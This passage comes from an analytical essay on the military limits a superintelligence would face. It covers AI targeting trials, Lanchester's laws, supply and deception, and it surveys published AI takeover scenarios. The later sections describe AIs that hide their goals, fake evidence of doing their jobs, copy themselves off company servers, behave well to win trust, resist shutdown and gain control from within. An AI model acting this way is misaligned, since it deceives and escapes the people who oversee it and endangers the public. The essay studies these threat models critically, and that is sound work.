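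A Space Force general who took part was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crew produced three in 16 minutes. But not all of the software's options would have worked. For example, it could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

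The next trial, in September 2025, required complete plans covering routes, fuel, timing, risk and the mix of forces. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) gives the official results. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. Human crews typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

The result is impressive, but it compares the best tool with typical human performance. Richards and Arrington add that the company behind the best tool had cleaned and standardised the data before the software processed it. The organisers also had to add bad weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include it. An officer who took part described some of the plans as about 80 per cent complete and a good foundation for people to build on.

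Human checking would cancel much of the gain in speed. Suppose the official times are for a single plan, and that an officer needs ten minutes to check any plan, whoever wrote it. Without checking, the software would produce a viable plan about every minute and the crew about every 40 minutes, making the software nearly 40 times as fast. With checking, the software would take about 11 minutes and the crew about 60, making the software only about five times as fast. An army could skip the checks, but it would then have to accept the mistakes the checks would have caught. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

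People may also refuse an AI's help. In a DARPA test some years ago, a fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could do anything, because he was convinced it would endanger him. The War Zone mentions this as an example of how much depends on trust. An AI that had to recruit human helpers without their government's approval would presumably have more trouble earning their trust.

The Air Force has continued the trials in 2026, testing several companies' tools together in May. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the first results again pointed to faster decisions. In a later trial, a Space Force officer led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, quotes one participant as saying both services face identical decision-making problems.

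These trials were still far from real war, since they took place in simulated combat in Las Vegas and each covered a limited part of an air operation. A real headquarters has to plan against an enemy who adapts, often over damaged networks, and Richards and Arrington warn that a small staff that relies on AI may have too few people to recover when a link fails. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, found few public tests of systems that plan an operation from start to finish, and described existing tools as fragmented and specialised. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reported in November that some early results in the American services had not lived up to the hype.

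Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Claude ran on Maven, a platform where, according to Park and colleagues, it helps analyse intelligence and prioritise possible targets. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in this campaign, even with AI's help. If he is right, finding targets faster did not make up for bombing's old weakness as a way to force a government to yield. The campaign is poor evidence about a superintelligence, since people still ran the rest of the system.

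### Large teams of AI agents

An AI that can copy itself could also put together very large teams at short notice. If a company set 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematical problem for four days, they would do 960,000 hours of work, as much as one agent would do in about 110 years without a break. No university could hire 10,000 mathematicians for four days and organise them in that time.

Mathematics suits large teams unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a wrong idea wastes only computing time, and one success makes up for thousands of failures. When an attack fails, an army loses vehicles and alerts the enemy, and nobody can prove beforehand that an attack will work. Agents working on a proof would also have no opponent trying to deceive them or cut them off from each other.

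Deception is a particular danger for copies because they may all make the same mistake. Suppose a decoy has a one-in-ten chance of fooling a commander. Among 100 human commanders who judge independently, it will fool about ten, and the others can cover for them. Among 100 identical copies that see the same thing, it may fool none or all. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the copies face a one-in-ten chance of all being fooled at once. This could also weaken defence in depth, which works partly because the second position does not usually fail for the same reason as the first.

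White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that automated decision-making is vulnerable to deception and misses rare surprises. A superintelligence would presumably be deceived less often than current systems, and it could send a correction to every copy it could still reach. It could also train its copies differently from one another so that they made different mistakes, but they would then understand each other less well, which would weaken one of the main reasons to use copies.

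Copies that pass on useful lessons within minutes could pass on bad habits just as fast.

A superintelligence might be able to keep its copies honest, but if it could not, they would be dangerous subordinates. If one unit falsely reported that it had cleared a village and headquarters believed the report, neighbouring units might start making false reports too, and headquarters would plan its next attack around villages the enemy still held.

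## Numbers, supply and information as limits on a better-coordinated force

Even if a superintelligence solved all of these problems, so that every unit in its force was well trained, reported honestly and worked smoothly with the others, it could still meet an enemy with many more machines. It would still have to build its own machines and move them to the front, and the enemy would still be trying to hide.

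### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester's laws are useful here because they ignore command and supply, and ask only how much better each machine has to be to beat a larger number of worse ones. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives them in a few lines. Let A and B be the numbers of machines on the two sides, and let a and b be the number of enemy machines that each one destroys per minute. If every machine can always find a target and aim at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

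dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating that gives the square law:

aA² − bB² = constant

A side's strength is the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines, which is aA² for side A and bB² for side B. If aA² is larger than bB² at the start, it stays larger, so only side B can be wiped out. Doubling each machine's effectiveness doubles a side's strength, but doubling the number of machines quadruples it, because they fire twice as many shots and divide the enemy's fire among twice as many targets.

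The second advantage disappears when artillery fires blindly into an area, because its shells hit more soldiers when the area is more crowded. Each side's rate of loss then depends on the size of both forces, so dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB. The same steps give the linear law, in which aA − bB stays constant and numbers count no more than effectiveness. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) interprets the linear law as a series of one-on-one duels, in which the larger side's spare fighters wait their turn.

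### Three hundred aircraft against 950

The RAND report on AI and future warfare uses the square law to argue for large numbers of cheap aircraft. In its example, as ScienceBlog describes it, 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference.

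ScienceBlog also describes the fighters as killing nine enemies for each one they lose, which is a different assumption. Under the square law, they would achieve that ratio only if the two sides were equal in number. Against 950 drones, they start by destroying 2.8 for each loss, and the ratio worsens as the battle continues. If they destroyed nine for each loss throughout, the linear law would apply, and they would destroy all 950 drones while losing about 106 fighters. The other 194 would survive.

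The choice of law also determines whether the cheaper force can win for less money. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the drones in the example had the same price advantage, 950 of them would cost as much as about 200 of the better fighters, and the winning side would have spent a third less than the losing side. Under the linear law, it would take more than 2,700 drones to win, and they would cost almost twice as much as the fighters.

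Even under the square law, it takes three times the numbers to cancel a ninefold advantage, so the drones must cost at most a third as much to be worth buying. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that autonomous aircraft could be cheaper than crewed ones, but warns that their costs may grow. Its comparison leaves out development and upkeep. Upkeep may cost less for autonomous aircraft, since RAND expects that an air force could store them for years like missiles and would have no pilots to keep in practice.

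RAND based the ninefold figure on a comparison of the Me 262 jet and the propeller-driven P-51D Mustang of 1945, and suggests that it is about the largest advantage to expect over a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for such a general limit. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which the advantage was 27 to one and the larger force still won. Under the square law, slightly more than five times as many aircraft would cancel even that advantage. A superintelligence might also design weapons with a greater advantage than either figure, since past human designs do not set an upper limit.

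### Which law real battles follow

According to MacKay, Lanchester intended the square law for aerial combat. But losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War do not follow it, and massing aircraft did not bring the advantage it predicts. This is a serious problem for an example that applies the law to aircraft.

MacKay suggests one possible reason is that a few superior machines among a crowd of enemies can find targets easily, while most of the crowd cannot get a shot at them. He models the early part of such a battle by giving each superior machine the same chance of being hit however many enemies there are. With RAND's numbers, the fighters would destroy about 720 drones while losing half their own force. They would then win the rest of the battle even if it followed the square law.

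The fighters could also win by catching the drones in separate groups. The table shows how the same two forces would do under different assumptions. In its last row, a side's strength rises with its numbers to the power of only 0.7, as in an analysis of past battles that MacKay cites.

| How the battle works | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, everyone fighting at once | Cheap drones | 304 of 950 |
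| Square law, drones arriving in two equal waves | Superior fighters | 200 of 300 |
| Linear law, nine drones for each fighter | Superior fighters | 194 of 300 |
| MacKay's crowded battle, then the square law | Superior fighters | 129 of 300 |
| Strength rising with numbers to the power of 0.7 | Superior fighters | 199 of 300 |

The cheap drones win only in the first row. None of these laws is reliable enough to settle the question. MacKay reports that the square law fits the battle of Kursk rather badly, and that researchers who adjusted the exponents to fit different battles got very different answers. The National Academies call the simple equations largely irrelevant to the Pentagon's combat modelling, which uses computer simulations. Some newer models account for distance. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, simulates two swarms of drones and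 varies the range of their weapons as well as their numbers and rate of fire.

The second row matters most for a superintelligence, because good coordination lets a smaller force catch a larger one while it is divided. But with 100 fighters instead of 300, the superintelligence would have to catch the 950 drones in at least eleven separate groups and beat them one after another. The enemy could prevent this by keeping his drones together.

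The equations also assume that neither side runs out of ammunition. An older RAND study of a war over Taiwan assumed that every American missile hit and every Chinese missile missed. Chinese forces still overwhelmed the Americans, who could not keep enough aircraft in the air. Six fighters with eight missiles each can shoot down at most 48 aircraft, however well they coordinate.

### Making and moving things

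A commander also cannot send every machine to fight. MacKay considers a force of N units, of which P fight and the rest support them. If each fighting unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units behind it, the force's strength under the square law is proportional to P² × (N − P)/P, which simplifies to P(N − P). This is largest when half the units are in support. A superintelligence might need less support because it would waste fewer journeys, but its machines would still need fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

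Planning can shorten some supply delays more than others. A cargo ship doing 20 knots takes about 12 days to cross the 11,000 kilometres from California to Taiwan. Planners can choose the cargo better, or have the ship loaded and waiting near Taiwan before the war starts, but they can do little to shorten the voyage if the ship is still in California when the supplies are needed.

New weapons take years to develop and produce in quantity. Suppose a missile interceptor needs three years of design, one year of flight tests, two years to build a factory and four years to produce enough interceptors. A superintelligence that finished the design in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to seven. It could save another year by building the factory during the tests, but if a test revealed a fault, some of the new machinery might be useless. Simulation can replace many of the tests, but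 not all.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, concede much of this. They write that even if it provided the design for a missile defence that could stop a nuclear second strike, the speed of construction "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity". Such a defence would be unusually demanding because it would have to stop nearly every warhead. If an enemy launched 400 warheads and each interceptor had a 90 per cent chance of success, firing two interceptors at each warhead would let about four through. Firing three at each would make it more likely than not that none got through, but would require 1,200 interceptors, each within reach of its assigned warhead.

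Shortages of materials and parts can also hold up production. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for drone components and on Taiwan for the most advanced AI chips. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of itself a superintelligence could run. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that the American military must address before it can adopt AI quickly, using autonomous drones as the example.

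These delays matter more in a long war. The defence scholar Peter Layton, citing a RAND study of what China has learned from Ukraine, describes a war in which American industry cannot replace losses quickly, so the American lead in technology shrinks. A superintelligence that began with a few excellent machines could have the same problem.

The best reply is that a superintelligence would also improve the factories. It could design weapons that existing plants can make from common parts, and it could build automated factories that make the machinery for more factories. Increasing output a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. Nobody knows how short the doubling time could get. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether AI will remove economic bottlenecks, and cite the legal requirements for building a factory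 as one that might remain. An AI that ignored the law would avoid that obstacle, but it would have to build its factories where nobody could stop it.

### An enemy who hides

The RAND team thinks AI may thicken the fog of war, because it can help forces hide as well as search. ScienceBlog describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", AI systems that manage deception across a whole force. They would direct swarms of decoys, produce false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. AI could make deception routine, whereas in the past it often depended on a few talented amateurs.

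RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary that War on the Rocks first published, explains why finding a hidden enemy is hard even with good sensors. Radar satellites, drones, cameras and people's selfies produce an enormous amount of data, most of it irrelevant, noisy or false. The searcher has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle and where it is going. If two satellite pictures each show ten similar lorries, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them up. A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but nobody knows a method for three or more that is fast in every case.

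Mathematicians call problems of this kind NP-hard, and the RAND report argues from this that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, while a commander usually needs only a good guess about a fairly ordinary one. The hider's task can also be NP-hard. In some mathematical models, it is hard even to approximate the choice of true facts to conceal that would most mislead an opponent.

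The report's other argument, that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have, is much stronger. Suppose ten covered lorries leave a base and one carries a missile launcher. If the sensors record no difference between them, the best possible analyst has the same one-in-ten chance as anyone else of picking the right one.

A superintelligence could still do better by choosing what to look for. The loaded lorry is heavier than the others, so the superintelligence might send a drone to photograph the tracks at a muddy crossing. Suppose this check identifies the real launcher 90 per cent of the time and wrongly picks out an ordinary lorry 10 per cent of the time. One positive result raises the chance that a lorry is the launcher from 10 to 50 per cent, and a second, independent positive result raises it to 90 per cent. Each check takes time and risks losing a drone. If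 the enemy has loaded the other nine lorries with concrete, the tracks won't reveal which one is the launcher.

Decoys also increase the number of weapons the searcher needs. If each of the 400 warheads in the earlier example travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the defence would need 12,000 interceptors instead of 1,200. The enemy would need only 3,600 decoys, which might be little more than balloons.

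Hiding may not always win. Hendrycks and colleagues mention AI-generated deception among the possible results of advanced AI, but they also list a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and systems that find every mobile nuclear launcher. A superintelligence might invent sensors that make either possible, but it would then have to build and deploy them. Zachary Burdette and his RAND co-authors recommend that the American military use AI for deception, along with mass, mission command and cyber resilience. A superintelligence could follow the same advice, and if it had few machines, it might gain more from hiding them than from finding the enemy's.

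### Delay, cost and prevention

Some of these limits only delay a better-coordinated force, while others make its victory more expensive or stop it from achieving a particular aim.

| Limit | Usual effect | When it could prevent success |
|---|---|---|
| Building factories and testing designs | Delay | The war ends, or the enemy adapts, first |
| Moving machines and supplies | Delay | They arrive after the battle |
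| Scarce materials and chips | Delay and higher cost | The enemy controls the only source |
| A larger enemy force | Higher cost | The enemy stays together and the gap in numbers is too wide |
| Decoys | Higher cost | There are too few weapons to attack every possible target |
| Information the sensors did not record | Higher cost | The force has to act before it can look again |

An enemy can easily create a limit on information by choosing at random. If he rolls a die to decide which of six tunnels will hide his only missile launcher, and lets nobody see it go in, a searcher with one missile has a one-in-six chance of destroying it. Greater intelligence does not improve those odds, because the searcher can neither predict the roll nor observe its result. A searcher with six missiles can hit all six tunnels, so against a side with enough weapons the trick only increases the number of missiles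 needed.

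## Single weapons and whole campaigns in AI takeover scenarios

Writers who fear that AI could overthrow human governments, or kill everyone, have described how it might happen. Some of their scenarios depend on a single weapon, and others on a long campaign of persuasion, manufacturing and sabotage. Five questions help to compare them: what the attacker has to destroy or control, who or what carries out the attack, what supplies it, how the defenders respond, and what keeps the AI running afterwards. The last question is easy to forget, but computers need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, and people now provide nearly all of these.

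*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, another expects the builders to lose control of it, and the third expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. The first two camps mostly agree about how powerful the AI would be, so they often rely on the same military arguments.

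### A weapon that builds itself

The best-known scenario involving a single strike comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with an internet connection could soon do without human infrastructure. In his example, the system bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to do a small piece of laboratory work. This produces a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

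The machines in Yudkowsky's example need only sunlight and common elements from the air. The defenders never respond because they don't know an attack is coming, and afterwards the AI can use the same technology to build whatever it needs. The invention serves as a mine, a factory and a transport network as well as a weapon, so it is in effect an integrated military system in one machine rather than a pure wonder weapon. The example depends on whether such a machine is possible.

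He thinks it is, and calls the example a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would probably find something better. Proving that this technology could not work would therefore not refute him. But this defence makes his argument harder to test, because it replaces a weapon that engineers can examine with one that nobody has described. He notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they asked less often after the AI system AlphaFold 2 largely did it.

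How much warning people would get depends on how fast the self-replicating machines multiply. Growing from a microgram to a thousand tonnes takes about 50 doublings. That would take seven weeks at one doubling a day, or two days at one an hour. Secrecy matters much more if the machines multiply slowly.

Yudkowsky also argues that people have to get a dangerous AI's goals right on the first critical try, because a fatal mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. An AI attacker has a milder version of this problem. It can test parts of its weapon in a laboratory, but it cannot rehearse killing everyone, and a failed attempt might lead people to shut it down. A superintelligence might need fewer tests than human engineers do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

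### RAND's wonder weapon

Jim Mitre of RAND gave a US Senate subcommittee a more modest example in March 2025, a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, might suddenly produce such a "decisive wonder weapon".

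Here the attacker is a state, and its existing economy keeps the AI running. The attack depends on undiscovered flaws in the enemy's software and on access to its networks. A defender can weaken the attack by repairing flaws, disconnecting important systems and keeping backups. Even complete success would remove only the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyber weapons. The enemy might still have missiles and an army, so the weapon could decide a cyber conflict without deciding a war.

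Mitre does not claim that such a weapon is likely. In the same testimony he warns, by contrast, that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. He recommended that the government look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and plan for losing control of an AI.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky made a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that AIs would be no more capable than humans but would all want to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could succeed by force of numbers. In Biddle's terms, this is an argument from preponderance.

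Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and those copies could earn money to buy more computers.

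The AIs behave well until they can win. Most of them run in a few places, which people could attack or switch off, so they need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them, for money or under threat, or a government might agree to protect it. The AIs might also stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they are doing their jobs. From there they build or take over enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

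Karnofsky's own numbers cast doubt on his suggestion that a huge population of AIs could fit into a small space, perhaps underground. A chip roughly like those of the early 2020s, performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and using a kilowatt, could run ten copies. The full population of 300 million would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips are more efficient, but a site on that scale would still be hard to hide. Ten thousand copies would need only about a megawatt of computing capacity, which an ordinary-looking company could rent. A secret headquarters would therefore probably have to be small, and most of the copies would have to remain in data centres that people know about.

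### Staying inside the company

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the earlier essay on the conquistadors, co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4, whose goals differ from those the company intended. Researchers find signs of this in 2027, but a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and does not try to escape.

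Another co-author, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why Agent-4 stays inside its company. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. It might also get caught, which would unite people against it. An AI that stays can gain control of the company and then influence the government. Lifland thinks escape makes more sense for an AI that cannot shape its successor, since the company will replace it anyway.

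Agent-5 wins influence through ordinary lobbying and useful advice. According to AI 2027, the scenario would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries create special economic zones where AIs direct people in building robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves them both. A joint successor releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors.

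The defenders pay for nearly everything in this campaign, and they see little reason to resist because life is improving. Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. The biological weapon is therefore decisive for human extinction but not for the takeover. Lifland estimates the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

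He says the AI waits mainly to be sure it can survive without people. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would build about 32 million more by mid-2030, or one for every 250 people. Manufacturing in China alone employs around 100 million workers, so 32 million robots might be too few to run the world's mines, power stations and chip factories unless each did the work of many people. If output doubled every three months, they would build about 270 million by then. The scenario forecasts growth faster than one doubling a year, but describes the rate as very hard to predict.

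*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that a world which had cured cancer and ageing by early 2029 would also have much better defences against disease by 2030, perhaps including wearable devices that treat an infection as it begins. Local factories could make them without long supply chains. This is a good objection if people control those devices. In the scenario, however, the attacker designs most new technology, so the defenders would need medicine and manufacturing that the attacker had not designed and could not switch off.

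### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which hides its abilities and copies itself onto outside servers. According to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Sable cannot yet redesign itself without risking a change in its goals, so it expands in other ways. It replaces one of the company's public models with its own design, which gives it influence over millions of users. It raises money and recruits help through remote work, scams, bribery and criminal networks, and it sabotages rival AI projects.

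Sable then causes a pandemic that seems mild at first but later gives people cancer. As I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies* explains, the survivors depend on treatments that AI designs, so they devote even more computing power to AI. The scenario is unusually direct about what keeps the AI running, because the pandemic weakens people while Sable still needs them and gives them a reason to maintain its computers.

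The plan is also riskier than the one in AI 2027, because Sable attacks before it has a robot economy. If the disease killed too many engineers, or people traced it to an AI, the computers might stop. *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, calls the book's argument urgent but not well developed. One fictional success cannot show how often such a plan would work, but it does show that an AI could need people for years and still be dangerous to them.

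### What events have overtaken

Karnofsky used 2036 as a fairly early date for transformative AI, but that now looks late to many forecasters. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately ran very few AIs, but companies have deployed them as quickly as they could sell them. AI Futures reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

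The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it has been broadly right about direction. In February 2026, AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Later in the year, AI Futures raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

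Two of its political assumptions have fared worse. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but by early 2026 the leading companies were at most about two months apart. It also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but AI Futures thinks this has not happened. Closer competition could make a takeover from inside one company harder, because rivals could use their own AIs to look for misbehaviour. But Lifland warns that if the government trusts only one company's AI, that company could still crush the others. Competition could also make each company more reluctant to slow down.

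### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers a state that keeps control of its superintelligence. He cites the Coalition's sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft in the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of a few decades can achieve. He argues that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could give the United States a similar advantage over its rivals. He expected AGI by about 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* places that date at the early end of current forecasts, but notes that the whole range has been moving towards it.

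Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". But Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting suggest that low casualties are the part of the Gulf War that technology alone explains least well. The war is good evidence that a large technological lead can bring victory, but weaker evidence that it brings victory with few casualties against a careful opponent. Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence might produce a much larger lead than the Coalition had, and that it could supply the skill as well as the weapons.

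Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear power, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Even at a thousand interceptors per missile, stopping 400 missiles would take 400,000. His argument therefore depends on an enormous industrial campaign, and the rival could see the factories being built.

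In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual one or attack the project before it finished. The AI must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrents. They do not try to settle whether either condition will hold, but they argue that if both do, a race would be extremely dangerous, because a rival would have good reason to attack the project early and the builders would have little time to learn to control the AI. They add that success would give a few people in the winning country enough power to end its democracy.

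James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrents would survive because nobody can test a disarming strike on the real target. The defender can also use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a rival to disarm it might still strike first.

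Barnett and Scher (2025), two MIRI researchers who take the danger of superintelligence very seriously, treat military advantage as something a state would have to work for. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as one challenge for an American national project, separate from the challenges of keeping the lead and avoiding war.

Nuclear deterrence would work differently against an AI inside the defender's own institutions. An AI has no cities to protect, but it needs its data centres. In AI 2027, the American government could threaten those only by targeting sites on its own territory, and would first have to decide that its most trusted adviser was an enemy.

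### How far Biddle's theory applies

Biddle's theory covers only land campaigns between armies, so we cannot use it to judge whether an AI could kill most of the world's population. An attacker who wants only to kill does not need to cross defended ground or hold territory.

Some of the theory's ideas still apply once the killing starts. A weapon that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, mostly those who were isolated or well protected. Dispersion and concealment would help them as they help soldiers. To leave no survivors, an AI would have to search the oceans, mountains and polar stations, which is why AI 2027 includes drones as well as a disease. If the AI wanted only control, it could leave the survivors alone, provided they could not reach its power stations.

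Under this theory, the attacker also has a serious weakness. Unlike an army, a large data centre cannot spread out and hide, because it cannot move and its power lines, cooling equipment and heat reveal its location. In an open war fought early, people would know where most of the AI was. It could spread small copies around the world, but it would lose much of its computing power if the large sites stopped working. This helps explain why the AIs in AI 2027 and Karnofsky's scenario hide their aims until they control enough property, robots or officials.

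An AI that gains control from within mostly avoids the problem of surviving under fire, because the armed forces never receive an order to fight it. Talmadge's work on rulers who fear their own officers is more relevant than Biddle's, since the outcome depends on who obeys whom. In Ghana in 1966, roughly 500 soldiers from an army of about 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. They did not need to win a long war against the rest of the army, which they could not have done.

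### Coups with AI

People could also use AI to take over a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups have always required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to work, but if AI systems could replace them, a small group would no longer need their consent.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company chief might openly deploy AIs that obey only him. A developer might build secret loyalties into AIs that the army or government later adopts. Those AIs would appear to follow the law until the coup. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. These routes can also reinforce one another.

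AI 2027 includes a version of this danger in its more hopeful ending. People succeed in aligning a superintelligence, but with a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee then holds power over everyone else, though it happens to use that power fairly well.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish rules forbidding their systems to help with coups, test for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Militaries could require their AIs to obey the law and avoid relying on a single supplier. These measures would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to gain control from within. But they would have to be in place before militaries depended on AI, because afterwards people might need the same systems they were checking to carry out the checks.

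A human-led coup avoids some problems an AI acting alone would have. The plotters may already control the data centres, have legal authority over some of the armed forces and be able to give orders that look legitimate. Power stations and chip factories keep working because most people go to work as usual. Such a coup also requires much less of the technology, since the AIs have to replace only enough people for it to succeed despite refusals to cooperate.

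### The sceptics and the replies

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The researchers concluded that to kill everyone, an AI would have to adopt that goal, control the necessary physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and survive without human maintenance.

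The RAND team's list of requirements is useful for checking the scenarios. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario assumes that the last two are met, while most of AI 2027 is an attempt to show how an AI could meet them. However, an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone, so showing that extinction is difficult to cause does not show that a takeover is difficult. The AI might also use a method that the RAND team did not examine.

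In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step. They distinguish an AI's abilities from its power to change the world around it, and argue that people can limit that power even as the abilities grow. They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI widely, and to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. An AI would have to prove reliable in many less important jobs before anyone trusted it with an army. Meanwhile, people could restrict its access, monitor it and keep ways to switch it off, and defenders would have AI too.

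This is the best objection to stories in which governments quickly hand over control, but it relies heavily on organisations being cautious. A takeover from within needs only a few important organisations to move fast. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to approve it. Armed forces have not always been slow either, as US Central Command's use of Claude in the campaign against Iran shows. Lifland expects officials to feel pressure to use AI once they see colleagues getting more done with it. Testing an AI in less important jobs first would also give little protection if it behaved well to gain trust, as Agent-4 does.

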